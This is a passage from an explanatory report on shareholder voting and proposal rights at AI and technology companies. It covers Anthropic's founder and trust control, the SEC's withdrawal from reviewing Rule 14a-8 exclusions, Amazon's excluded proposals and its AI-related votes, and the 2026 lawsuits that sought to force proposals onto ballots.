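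Second, Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of all votes, while Palantir adjusts its Class F votes to the number represented at the meeting. Official results at Anthropic would therefore understate outside support even more. If 70% of Class A votes took part and 40% of those favored a proposal that the founders opposed, the official result would be about 16% in favor. At Palantir, the same 40% outside support would appear as 20%.

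Third, if a majority of Anthropic's participating founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Outside holders could then decide the result, whereas at Palantir a disagreement produces an abstention that counts against the proposal. Such a deadlock is unlikely while all seven founders take part, because at least four of them will always be on one side of a yes-or-no vote.

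### When Anthropic's shareholders could vote on a proposal

Nasdaq requires a newly listed company to hold its first annual meeting within a year of the end of its first fiscal year after listing, so Anthropic has until the end of 2027.

People who bought in the offering are unlikely to have a proposal on that ballot. Rule 14a-8's holding periods prevent even the largest of them from filing until November 2027, so their first realistic opportunity is the 2028 meeting. Someone with only $2,000 of stock would have to wait until late 2029. An employee or early investor who held voting shares before the offering might qualify sooner. Proposals for a company's first annual meeting are due "a reasonable time" before the company prints and sends its proxy materials, rather than on a fixed date.

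If the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8 before then, investors will have to rely on Delaware law and Anthropic's charter and bylaws. Under any of these rules, a proposal the founders oppose would fail.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has significant voting power through a dual-class share structure, according to Webull, a stock trading platform. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where listed companies can set much higher ownership requirements for shareholders who want to file proposals.

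OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A company does not have to publish such a draft until 15 days before it begins marketing its shares, so the submission did not publicly disclose the shares' voting rights. Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has also been a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. The foundation has a role similar to the Anthropic trust's, but unlike the trust it owns a large financial stake in the company.

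### Whether founder control protects a safety mission

The argument for Anthropic's structure is that safety can cost money. A company might need to delay a profitable model, and ordinary shareholders could then vote out the directors or sell the company to someone less careful. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot do either without support from the founders or the trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could make some investors value the stock less. That would be reasonable if they expect the board to put the company's mission ahead of their returns.

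Investors in companies with founder control have often done well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. The research also does not measure safety.

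The founders' votes do not protect Anthropic from commercial pressure that comes from sources other than shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and often criticizes the industry, estimates that the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It has to earn or borrow that money whoever controls the board. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most advanced AI unless its competitors do the same. He reads its central business plan as using AI to improve AI, which he says the company considers necessary to keep up with its rivals.

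The argument against the structure is that it protects the founders from investors who want more safety as well as from those who want more profit. An investor who thought Anthropic was neglecting its mission could file a proposal but could not win a vote or replace a director. The investor could sue, because Delaware law lets shareholders who own as little as $2 million of a listed company's stock claim in court that directors failed to balance the interests they must consider. The case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. People outside the company whom its AI might harm cannot sue under that provision.

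That leaves the trust as the main check on the founders. It can choose most of the board, a much stronger power than outside shareholders have at Alphabet, Meta or Palantir. Mowshowitz doubts that it will use this power for safety, since he sees its members as a good governance body without a focus on AI safety. He also reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's earlier charter, found that the charter did not settle who could enforce the trust's terms and that the agreement that did was not public.

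Palantir has no comparable trust, so its founders' control protects only their own judgment about which customers to serve and how to supervise them. The company argues that democratic governments, not technology companies, should decide how to use its software. Its outside shareholders cannot force it to test that position against what its customers have done.

Anthropic's founders could lose their special votes. The Class F share ends once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide general shareholder votes, including any on AI safety, but the trust would still choose most of the directors because its share has no expiration date.

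## Amazon, 2025 and 2026: exclusions before and after SEC staff stopped reviewing them

Each Amazon share carries one vote, so the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, cannot defeat a proposal alone as the founders of Alphabet and Meta can. But Amazon tries to keep more proposals off the ballot than Alphabet or Meta does. In 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed exclusions, Amazon filed twelve notices of proposals it intended to exclude, and four of those proposals still went to a vote. In 2026, after staff had stopped reviewing exclusions, it filed seven notices, and none of those proposals went to a vote.

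Most companies were more cautious than Amazon. The market as a whole excluded about one in five proposals in both seasons, and most AI proposals still reached the ballot. The AI proposal with the most support at Amazon asked how the company would meet its climate commitments while building data centers for AI. It won 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026.

### Twelve notices under the old system

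SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five of its twelve requests to exclude shareholder proposals in 2025, according to Glass Lewis. Proponents withdrew three proposals, and Amazon put the other four on the ballot. That ballot had at least eight shareholder proposals, so Amazon had tried to exclude up to half of them.

Companies had a reason to ask staff for a no-action letter even when their case for excluding a proposal was weak, because asking cost little beyond their lawyers' time. If staff refused, the company usually included the proposal in its proxy statement, as it would have done without asking. If staff agreed, proponents rarely challenged the letter in court.

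### The November 2025 statement

On November 17, 2025, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff handled these disputes, announced that it would no longer give its views on most exclusions. The change covered the season from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, and earlier requests that staff had not yet answered. The SEC (2025) cited a backlog of company filings after a long government shutdown and the extensive guidance already available to companies and proponents.

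Staff would still review requests to exclude a proposal on one ground, that it is improper under state law. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had suggested a month earlier that companies might use this ground against precatory proposals, and staff thought there was too little guidance on the question. A ruling in a company's favor could have threatened nearly every shareholder proposal, including every request for an AI report. No company requested a ruling on this ground that season.

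For all other grounds, staff offered a no-objection letter instead. To get one, a company had to state in its exclusion notice, as an "unqualified representation," that it had a reasonable basis to leave the proposal out. Staff then replied that, based solely on that assurance, they would not object. They did not check whether the assurance was justified or consider the proponent's arguments. The letter did not bind the SEC, which could still take enforcement action.

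Staff also wrote in a footnote that their earlier refusal to support an exclusion did not stop a company from finding a reasonable basis to exclude "the same or a similar proposal". The AFL-CIO's win over Apple in January 2024 therefore gives little protection to a proponent who copies that proposal's wording. If the November process had been in force then, Apple could have obtained a letter without staff weighing the AFL-CIO's reply, and the AFL-CIO would have had to sue to get its proposal to a vote, where it received 37.5%.

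In its January 2026 *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, the Council of Institutional Investors asked the SEC to reverse the process by the end of the season at the latest.

### Seven notices and a campaign against directors

Amazon filed its proxy statement on April 9, 2026, so its exclusion notices were due by January 19, nine weeks after the staff's announcement. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) contains four shareholder proposals, at most half as many as the year before. They concerned charitable partnerships, data centers and climate, the cost of Amazon's climate commitments, and an independent board chair. Amazon had not filed a notice to exclude any of them.

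Glass Lewis concluded that the lack of SEC review significantly affected Amazon's ballot. If a third of the seven disputed proposals had gone to a vote, as in 2025, shareholders would have had two or three more to consider. This comparison is rough because Amazon filed fewer notices in 2026 and may have tried to exclude only the proposals it had the strongest case against. It also excluded at most seven proposals, only slightly more than the five in 2025. The clearer change is that Amazon lost none of these disputes in 2026.

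In one of the proposals Amazon excluded, the proponent asked how US immigration policy and enforcement affect the company's operations, and pointed out that Amazon was the largest sponsor of H-1B visas for skilled workers in fiscal year 2025, with more than 10,000 such employees, according to PRI. A proposal on H-1B policy did reach a 2026 ballot at another company. Glass Lewis does not name the company, but its description of the ballot matches Meta's, and Meta filed no exclusion notices that year. Without staff review, whether shareholders can vote on a subject depends more on each company's willingness to exclude proposals about it.

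Five groups responded by asking shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors, as Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reported on April 20. The groups included SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and Investor Advocates for Social Justice. The directors were Jamie Gorelick, Jonathan Rubinstein, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and Patricia Stonesifer, all current or former members of the committee that the groups held responsible for the exclusions. The groups objected especially to the exclusion of new proposals, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*. They also objected to how long three of the directors had served: Stonesifer since 1997, Rubinstein since 2010 and Gorelick since 2012.

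The asset manager Mirabaud said it would vote against Rubinstein because of the omitted proposals. The campaign made the exclusions a public issue, but Barchart reported that every director won a majority at the May 20 meeting.

In January 2026, SEC staff also restricted the use of EDGAR, the agency's public filing system, by investors holding less than $5 million of a company's stock. This made it harder for small investors to run such campaigns because they had one less way to reach other shareholders before a meeting.

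### Reconciling the counts for the whole market

Several firms counted proposals across the market, using different dates and definitions. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, a review from the law firm Mayer Brown by Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, estimates how many proposals shareholders filed and how many notices companies sent. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, by McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, counts votes at meetings held from July through June. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* summarizes a report that tracked exclusions and recommends keeping Rule 14a-8.

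| What each source counted | 2025 season | 2026 season | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals filed | 951 | about 789 | −17% | Zepralka and colleagues |
| Exclusion notices or requests | more than 378 | about 191 | about −49% | Ising and colleagues for 2025, Zepralka and colleagues for 2026 |
| Proposals excluded by April 15 | 197 | 155 | −21% | Altiorem |
| Proposals voted on, July to June | 391 | 334 | −15% | McCarthy and colleagues |
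| Proposals voted on or awaiting a vote | 570 | 491 | −14% | Zepralka and colleagues |

Altiorem puts the fall in filings at about 20%, close to Mayer Brown's 17%. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, by Patterson, Harrison and Kalb of the consulting firm Aon, mentions estimates of a fall of as much as 40% to 50%. Those estimates are hard to believe, because a 40% fall from 951 would leave about 570 proposals for the whole season, and companies had already disclosed about 700 when Mayer Brown counted them.

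The two counts of votes differ by more than 150 proposals, probably because the firms covered different companies and periods, but both counts fell at nearly the same rate. Mayer Brown had counted 425 votes so far in 2026, and 66 proposals were still awaiting a vote. Leaving out the 66 pending proposals would make the decline appear to be 25% instead of 14%.

The number of votes fell slightly less than the number of filings. About 70% of the proposals that companies disclosed in 2026 went to a vote or were due to, compared with 66% in 2025.

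Companies filed about half as many notices in 2026 as in 2025, but exclusions fell by only about a fifth, roughly in line with the number of proposals filed. This is probably because companies now had to decide for themselves whether they could exclude a proposal. In 2025 they could ask SEC staff about a doubtful case and print the proposal if staff refused, so many requests never led to an exclusion. In 2026 most companies seem not to have filed notices in doubtful cases. They withdrew only 18 of the 191 notices that Mayer Brown counted. Another 158 received no-objection letters, and in 15 cases the company did not ask for a reply.

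The end of staff review also cannot explain most of the decline since 2024 in the number of proposals put to a vote. McCarthy and colleagues counted 627 proposals voted on in the 2024 season and 391 in the 2025 season, before staff stopped reviewing exclusions. Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, the stricter guidance issued in 2025, applied for part of that season.

The number of votes fell modestly in 2026, but their subjects changed a lot. Votes on governance proposals, which cover matters such as board structure and voting rights, rose from 118 to 164, while all other votes fell 38%, from 273 to 170. Most of the growth in governance votes came from proposals for an independent board chair, which rose from 21 to 56.

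In 2025 the AFL-CIO asked Amazon for an outside assessment of how well its board oversees AI's human rights risks, according to ICCR, a coalition of investors that includes many religious groups. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's reserve fund asked for an independent chair instead. Brandon Rees argued at the meeting that a chair other than Bezos would strengthen oversight, because Bezos owns other businesses that have contracts or potential business with Amazon. An independent chair might also improve oversight of AI, but unlike the 2025 request, this one did not oblige the board to explain its position on AI.

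### Why companies did not exclude more

The main deterrent to excluding proposals was the risk of a lawsuit. Unlike a no-action letter, a no-objection letter gave a judge nothing to rely on, because staff had not reviewed the arguments. Zepralka and colleagues found that the threat of litigation affected many companies' decisions. Proponents sued in six cases, which the next section describes.

Printing a proposal costs less than defending a lawsuit for excluding it. The SEC estimates that repeal would save companies about $49,000 per proposal, which would not pay for much litigation. Patterson and colleagues found that many companies let proposals onto the ballot, particularly when they expected little support. This helps most AI proposals, which usually win too few votes to worry a board. Companies have more reason to fight a proposal that is likely to pass, though its proponent may also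 be wealthier and able to afford a lawsuit.

Proxy advisors put some pressure on companies that excluded proposals. ISS warned that it might recommend voting against directors at companies that did not clearly explain an exclusion, and Glass Lewis said it would point out omitted proposals in its research. Some proponents could also threaten to send shareholders their own proxy materials. Trillium, the investment firm that filed on Alphabet's emissions, told BJ's Wholesale Club that it would do this, and the retailer agreed to include Trillium's proposal on greenhouse gases.

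These pressures are weaker for a company like Amazon, which can easily afford a lawsuit and receives enough proposals to make exclusion routine. Its directors had also just won re-election over the groups' objections. Other companies' restraint in 2026 may not last if exclusions turn out to have few consequences.

### Which proposals lost out

Of the exclusions that Altiorem describes, 35% were based on technical defects, and about half of those concerned proof of ownership. SEC staff would probably have decided most of the proof-of-ownership exclusions the same way, because they depend on the contents of a broker's letter.

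The loss of review mattered more for ordinary business, which accounted for 28% of the 155 exclusions. In about 64% of those cases, or roughly 28 proposals, earlier staff letters did not clearly settle whether the company could exclude the proposal. Most were new or revised requests. In another 22%, about ten proposals, the exclusion appeared to go against earlier staff decisions. These numbers are small, but there are also few AI proposals. Zepralka and colleagues counted only 20 in 2026, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024.

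Exclusions for substantial implementation also increased, making up 23% of the total, compared with 7.8% and 11.6% in the two previous seasons. This ground for exclusion could become a serious obstacle to AI proposals, because a company that applies the test to itself can more easily decide that its existing AI reports are enough.

These problems have so far affected few AI proposals. Since 2024, an average of about 90% of those filed each year have gone to a vote. Many of the 2026 requests, including those on training data and data centers, repeated wording that shareholders had already voted on. The risk is greater for proposals about newer subjects, such as agents that act without supervision, because SEC staff will no longer write letters establishing whether shareholders may vote on them.

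### Amazon's votes on AI

| Year | Request | Proponent | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A board committee on AI's human rights risks | AFL-CIO | 9.7% |
| 2025 | Report on data centers and climate commitments | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | 20.1% |
| 2025 | Report on the use of outside data to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.8% |
| 2026 | Report on data centers and climate commitments | As You Sow | 18.4% |
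| 2026 | Worker advisory council on AI | United for Respect | 0.001% |

The National Legal and Policy Center made the same training data request at Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The 10.8% vote at Amazon comes from PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*. That was above the 5% threshold for a first resubmission, but the group could file only one proposal per company and chose a different one in 2026.

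Its new proposal asked Amazon to report on the cost and impact of its climate commitments. Amazon aims to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040 under the Climate Pledge, which it co-founded in 2019. According to PRI, the group wanted to know how the board had reconsidered the pledge since 2019, given the company's growing AI spending and energy use. The board replied that the requested financial reporting would be impractical and potentially misleading.

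The data center proposal came from the other political side but raised the same conflict between AI and the 2040 goal. In the 2026 version, set out in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at AMAZON.COM, INC*, shareholders asked Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate commitments given the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and its planned data centers. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, the contact for the group's investor memo *Vote Yes* (2026), told the meeting that emissions from electricity had risen nearly 40% between 2022 and 2024.

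Amazon's board answered that its reporting already dealt with the issue. It noted that carbon intensity, or emissions relative to sales, fell 4% in 2024 while the business grew 11%. But if both figures use the same measure of sales, total emissions rose 6% to 7% (0.96 × 1.11 = 1.066). A net-zero goal depends on total emissions, so the board's figures support the proponents' question.

In its first year, the data center request won nearly as large a share of the vote as the top shareholder proposal of 2025, although other environmental requests were losing support. The top proposal, on warehouse working conditions, won 22%, half of what a similar one won in 2022, according to GeekWire (2025). Support for a proposal on plastic packaging fell from 49% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2025.

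ICCR reports a 2025 result of 23.2%, while Glass Lewis reports 20.1%. Excluding a single holder who cast about 13% of the votes, all against, would raise the result from 20.1% to 23.2%, so ICCR may have left out Bezos's shares.

The request received 18.4% of the vote in 2026, above the 15% threshold that applies after two votes, so shareholders can bring it back in 2027. It would then need 25% to return in 2028. Amazon could argue that proposals on its climate goals in general count as the same subject. If that argument succeeded, the 25% threshold would apply sooner.

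### The proposal that won 0.001%

The worker council proposal was not on Amazon's printed ballot. Joan Morris, an Amazon warehouse worker in East Point, Georgia, presented it as a floor proposal at the May 2026 meeting, according to Barchart. The text, published by the retail worker organizing group United for Respect (2026), called for Amazon to set up an independent council on AI and automation. Hourly warehouse and frontline workers would hold most of the seats, alongside worker advocates and outside experts. The council would review systems used in hiring, scheduling, discipline, pay and dismissal.

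United for Respect argued that such systems could amplify bias, increase staff turnover and expose Amazon to legal penalties. It cited fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue under the EU's AI Act, but that maximum applies to banned uses of AI. The maximum for breaching the rules on hiring and worker management systems is 3%.

Amazon's list of voting items did not include the council, so only people who voted at the meeting or had made special arrangements could support it. The 0.001% support is therefore almost no evidence of what investors wanted, though Glass Lewis treats it as a sign that they did not want to override the board.

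The result also suggests that Amazon used its discretionary authority to vote the proxies it held against the proposal. Otherwise, only the few shares voted at the meeting would have counted, and the proposal would probably have received a much larger percentage. Amazon is worth about $2.8 trillion, so the supporters held at most 0.001% of the company, or about $28 million of stock.

The proposal might well have done poorly on a normal ballot too, as the AFL-CIO's request for a board committee did in 2024 with 9.7% of the vote. But that is nearly ten thousand times the floor proposal's 0.001%. A proposal left off the company's proxy card can lose almost all of its support before anyone considers its merits. The floor proposal did let a warehouse worker present the request to Amazon's management in front of other shareholders, which a successful exclusion would have prevented.

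### The August 2026 statement and companies' remaining duties

On August 14, 2026, SEC staff stopped answering companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, including those based on state law, and ended no-objection letters. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* took effect immediately and has no end date. In November 2025, staff had cited the government shutdown and limited the change to one season. In August they said only that they needed to focus on reviewing companies' other filings and that enough guidance existed.

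That reasoning is weak for the state-law ground. In November, staff had remained willing to rule on that ground because guidance was lacking, but no company had asked for a ruling, so they had issued no letters that could provide guidance.

Companies' duties have not changed, including the 80-day deadline for exclusion notices and the burden of proof. The notice must contain the proposal, the company's reasons and, if those reasons depend on state or foreign law, a lawyer's supporting opinion.

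Under the rule, companies should also cite the most recent authority, such as earlier staff letters, where possible. Those letters will become less useful as proposals raise subjects that staff never considered. Keel, May and colleagues note in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that the rule does not specify how detailed a company's explanation must be.

Keel and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Day, also argue that the August change matters less than it appears, because a no-objection letter was never a judgment on the company's case. They are right about the legal risk, which is much the same as in the 2026 season. Proponents lost more in November, when staff stopped considering their side. The SEC can still enforce the rule, but a proponent who disputes a notice can no longer get an answer from its staff and has to persuade the company or go to court.

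## Suing to get a proposal onto the ballot

A proponent can ask a federal court to order a company to print a proposal it has left out. Such suits were rare while SEC staff settled most disputes. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following The SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, then five within a month in early 2026, after staff stopped reviewing most exclusions. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) puts the season's total at six. None of the six concerned AI.

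### What a proponent has to show

Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits soliciting proxies in violation of SEC rules, but it does not expressly let shareholders sue. Courts have inferred that right, called a private right of action. The leading decision on shareholder proposals is Roosevelt v. Du Pont (1992), which Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote as a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

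BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer that one of the six proponents sued, argued that the Supreme Court had undermined this right in 2001, when it refused to infer a right to sue under certain civil rights regulations. Federal district courts in Texas and Delaware had already rejected that argument in shareholder proposal cases. Judge Leo Sorokin (2026) also rejected it in *DiNapoli v. BJ's Wholesale Club Holdings, Inc.*, and noted that BJ's had cited no federal decision in its favor. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan left the question open in *As You Sow v. Chubb Limited*, although the appeals court above hers decided *Roosevelt*. A company could still raise the argument in a higher court, and a win there could end these suits.

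The company's burden of proof under Rule 14a-8 would help a proponent at trial, but there is rarely time for one before the company prints its proxy statement. The proponent therefore asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can issue before deciding the case. To get one, the proponent must clearly show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair
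- that harm outweighs the burden on the company
- the order would serve the public interest

In practice this shifts much of the burden back to the proponent. Sooknanan denied As You Sow an injunction because the group had not shown that its proposal fell outside the ordinary business exclusion, though she said further briefing might convince her.

BJ's sent its exclusion notice on February 12, 2026, and planned to finish its proxy materials on April 28. That left the proponent, New York State's public pension fund, 75 days to hire lawyers, sue and get a ruling. The fund sued on March 2, and Sorokin ruled on April 22. He had raised the possibility of a full trial before the deadline, but neither side would commit to one. BJ's estimated that adding the proposal would cost about $30,000 before it mailed the materials and about $300,000 afterward.

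A proponent with a good case can lose by waiting too long to sue. Sorokin called irreparable harm a close issue, because a shareholder can usually submit the proposal again the next year. In 2019 a New Jersey judge denied a Johnson & Johnson shareholder an injunction partly for that reason, and partly because the shareholder asked for it weeks after the company had sent out its proxy materials. The pension fund sued about two weeks after learning of the exclusion, which helped persuade Sorokin. As You Sow waited almost two months, and Chubb argued that the delay should defeat the suit.

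A suit that comes too late for one meeting can still help at the next. In June 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy group, and a conservative investment fund sued Airbnb over proposals missing from that year's ballot. Heritage held about 360 Airbnb shares, according to Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), the legal group that represented both plaintiffs. A judge let their main claim proceed in February 2026. Airbnb agreed to include their proposals a month later, according to the group's *Lawsuit Challenges Airbnb Over Shareholder Viewpoint Discrimination*.

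### The six suits of the 2026 season

| Proponent and company | Request | Company's ground | Federal court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City pension funds v. AT&T | Publish workforce diversity data | Ordinary business | New York | Settled in nine days; AT&T included the proposal |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation v. Axon | Disclose political spending | Ordinary business | Washington, DC | Settled in 20 days; Axon agreed to disclose |
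| Masters v. PepsiCo | Report on animal welfare in the supply chain | Procedural defects | New York | Settled in one day; PepsiCo included the proposal |
| New York State pension fund v. BJ's | Assess deforestation risks of store brands | Ordinary business | Massachusetts | Injunction granted; BJ's printed the proposal |
| As You Sow v. Chubb | Report on recovering climate losses from those responsible | Ordinary business | Washington, DC | Injunction denied; As You Sow filed an amended complaint |
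| Fonds des Missions v. UnitedHealth | Report on healthcare effects of ten years of acquisitions | Ordinary business | Washington, DC | Injunction denied; proponent dropped the case |

The cases settled quickly. AT&T had a no-objection letter from SEC staff, but Ropes & Gray's *New York City Pension Funds Challenge Exclusion of Shareholder Proposal in Court* explains that such a letter does not protect a company from a suit. The PepsiCo dispute was about whether the company had properly notified an individual shareholder of a defect in her filing.

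In *Nathan Cummings Foundation v. Axon Enterprise, Inc*, Laura Campos (2026) writes that the foundation sued reluctantly because the staff's withdrawal seemed to leave it no other option. *From No‑Action to Court Action* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the judge ordered the two sides to work on a solution. Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, agreed to publish its policies on political spending and certain contributions over five years. The foundation got what it wanted without a vote, and in return promised not to file another political spending proposal during that time.

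### Why one proponent won and two lost

All three rulings depended on whether the proposal focused on a significant social policy issue or on the company's routine business. As You Sow had asked the insurer Chubb whether it would benefit from pursuing "subrogation" claims for climate losses, in which an insurer tries to recover what it has paid on a claim from whoever caused the damage. Sooknanan accepted that climate change was a significant issue but found that the proposal was about how Chubb handles claims.

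Fonds des Missions, a Catholic charity in Quebec, asked UnitedHealth to describe the "healthcare consequences" of all its acquisitions over ten years. Judge Rudolph Contreras found the request too broad because it included small, routine purchases. He contrasted it with a proposal at the hospital company HCA that targeted hospital acquisitions and named measures such as physician departures, according to the Becker's article *Court denies shareholder's bid to force UnitedHealth to report on acquisition impact*.

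The BJ's proposal was limited to deforestation linked to the company's store brands, which make up a quarter of sales. It asked only for an assessment and left the method to management, so Sorokin also rejected the claim that it micromanaged the company.

Sorokin disagreed with the legal reasoning in Trinity v. Wal-Mart (2015), in which the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania let Walmart omit a proposal on its sale of guns. The majority held that a policy issue must be "divorced" from the details of a company's core business. Sorokin found no such requirement in the SEC's releases and followed the concurring judge, whose reading SEC staff had endorsed in 2015. Sooknanan and Contreras did not have to choose between the two readings.

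### How an AI proposal would fare

Marchis-Mouren and Lapore's *2026 Proxy Season Review* reports that companies omitted four of the 24 AI proposals filed in 2026. None of those omissions led to one of the six suits, so how a judge would treat an AI proposal must be inferred from three preliminary rulings, none of which binds other courts.

The AFL-CIO's 2024 proposal to Apple, which survived staff review, would be at risk in court. It asked about the company's use of AI in general, so a judge could object, as Contreras did, that the report would cover mundane matters. Apple made much the same complaint, citing building security. The staff letter in the AFL-CIO's favor would carry little weight, since both sides in the BJ's case agreed that such letters deserve only "minimal reliance".

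The requests about data centers and climate targets at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have a better chance because, like the BJ's proposal, they concern a recognized policy issue and a particular part of the business. The human rights proposal at Microsoft is also fairly strong. Microsoft could argue that supervising customers is routine, but the proposal is about how well Microsoft's checks prevent abuses and wouldn't dictate whom the company serves.

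A court's ruling on a request about training data is harder to predict. The request deals with one activity and with specific harms, such as loss of privacy. But gathering data is as basic to an AI developer as handling claims is to an insurer, and a judge who saw the proposal as one about data sourcing could follow Sooknanan. The risk is greatest in Delaware, where Trinity is binding.

None of the 2026 proposals at Alphabet and Meta covered dangerous capabilities. An investor who wanted to raise the subject could ask a company to assess whether its most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that request would have a clear focus. A request to withhold a model from sale would be more like the gun proposal at Walmart. Asking whether more safety testing would benefit the company would invite the objection that defeated As You Sow, because the subject would be business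 strategy.

The company might also raise new arguments in court. BJ's cited only ordinary business in its notice to the SEC, then told Judge Sorokin that the proposal was also vague and improper under state law. He considered both arguments because the fund's lawyer conceded that BJ's could raise vagueness late. Grannis, Wang and colleagues point out in *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions* that Chubb likewise added the argument in court that it had already substantially implemented the request. An AI company with a long transparency report could easily make the same argument.

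### Who can afford to sue

The BJ's case took 51 days from complaint to order, and the order was the fiftieth document on the docket. The fund's lawyers wrote a complaint, a motion, a reply and an opposition to BJ's request for dismissal, and argued at a hearing. Assuming this took 150 to 300 hours at $500 to $1,000 an hour, it cost between $75,000 and $300,000. Even the low estimate is 2.5 times what BJ's said it would cost to add the proposal before mailing. BJ's probably spent a similar amount, since its lawyers answered the motion, sought dismissal and prepared sworn statements from executives.

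Sorokin also required the fund to post a $20,000 bond to cover BJ's costs if the injunction proved wrongful. Each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, though courts have sometimes made companies pay a successful proponent's legal fees.

For an investor with the minimum $2,000 of stock, the low estimate is more than 37 times the value of the holding. Public pension funds can afford to sue, and so can large unions such as the AFL-CIO, which has paid for its own proxy materials. Smaller proponents need an organization's support. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals represented the PepsiCo shareholder, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, represented As You Sow. Fonds des Missions, which owned more than $2,000 of UnitedHealth stock according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), hired a small Washington law firm. The Catholic orders that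 file AI proposals might be able to do the same. An individual such as the shareholder who filed a proposal on Microsoft's data centers would probably have to accept an exclusion.

Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues write in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that some companies excluded proposals after judging that smaller shareholders were less likely to sue. They add that proposals on emerging issues such as AI suffered because no staff guidance covered them. The petitioners have an interest in the matter, since they want staff review restored and include Thomas DiNapoli, the trustee who sued BJ's. But companies do have an incentive to exclude proposals from shareholders who are unlikely to sue.

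### ExxonMobil against Arjuna Capital

Companies can sue proponents too. They usually ask for a declaratory judgment, a ruling that they may exclude the proposal. The Texas decision that upheld shareholders' right to sue came from such a suit by the engineering company KBR against John Chevedden, who files more governance proposals than anyone else.

The best-known example is ExxonMobil's suit in January 2024 against Arjuna Capital, which files AI proposals at Microsoft, and Follow This, a Dutch climate group. They had asked the oil company to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. ExxonMobil sued in a Texas federal court without first asking SEC staff whether it could exclude the proposal. It argued that the proposal concerned ordinary business and had won too little support in earlier years to be resubmitted. The resubmission argument was strong, because a similar request had won only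 about a tenth of the vote in 2023.

The two groups withdrew the proposal within weeks, but ExxonMobil kept suing, arguing that they could file it again. In May Judge Mark Pittman dismissed Follow This from the case because his court had no jurisdiction over it, and let the case against Arjuna continue. Arjuna then promised never again to file a proposal on climate change or greenhouse gases at ExxonMobil. Pittman dismissed the case as moot in June without deciding whether the company could have excluded the proposal.

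Arjuna's promise gave ExxonMobil more than a favorable ruling would have, because a ruling would have settled one proposal and the promise permanently covers a whole subject. The Nathan Cummings Foundation got disclosure in exchange for its five-year promise to Axon, but Arjuna got only an end to the suit. Arjuna remained active on AI, and its misinformation proposal was on Microsoft's ballot that December. The case showed small investment firms that withdrawing a proposal may not end the legal expense. CalPERS, the California pension fund, voted against ExxonMobil's directors in protest, but shareholders re-elected all of them.

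Such suits could become more attractive now that SEC staff no longer answer companies' letters. A company that wants an authoritative answer before it prints its proxy materials can get one only from a court.

### Whether courts make clearer law

The best argument for leaving these disputes to judges is that they explain their decisions. SEC staff gave the AFL-CIO and Apple a few sentences, while Judge Sorokin wrote 30 pages on a similar question. Judges also do not change their reading of the rule with each administration, as staff did in 2021 and 2025, and higher courts can correct a judge's mistakes.

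The 2026 season produced little clarity. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026) notes that three courts applied the same rule and reached seemingly different conclusions. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the proposals, but there is also a real dispute over Trinity, which no appeals court has resolved. None of the rulings was final. Sooknanan wrote that the short timetable made it easier for her to raise questions than to answer them.

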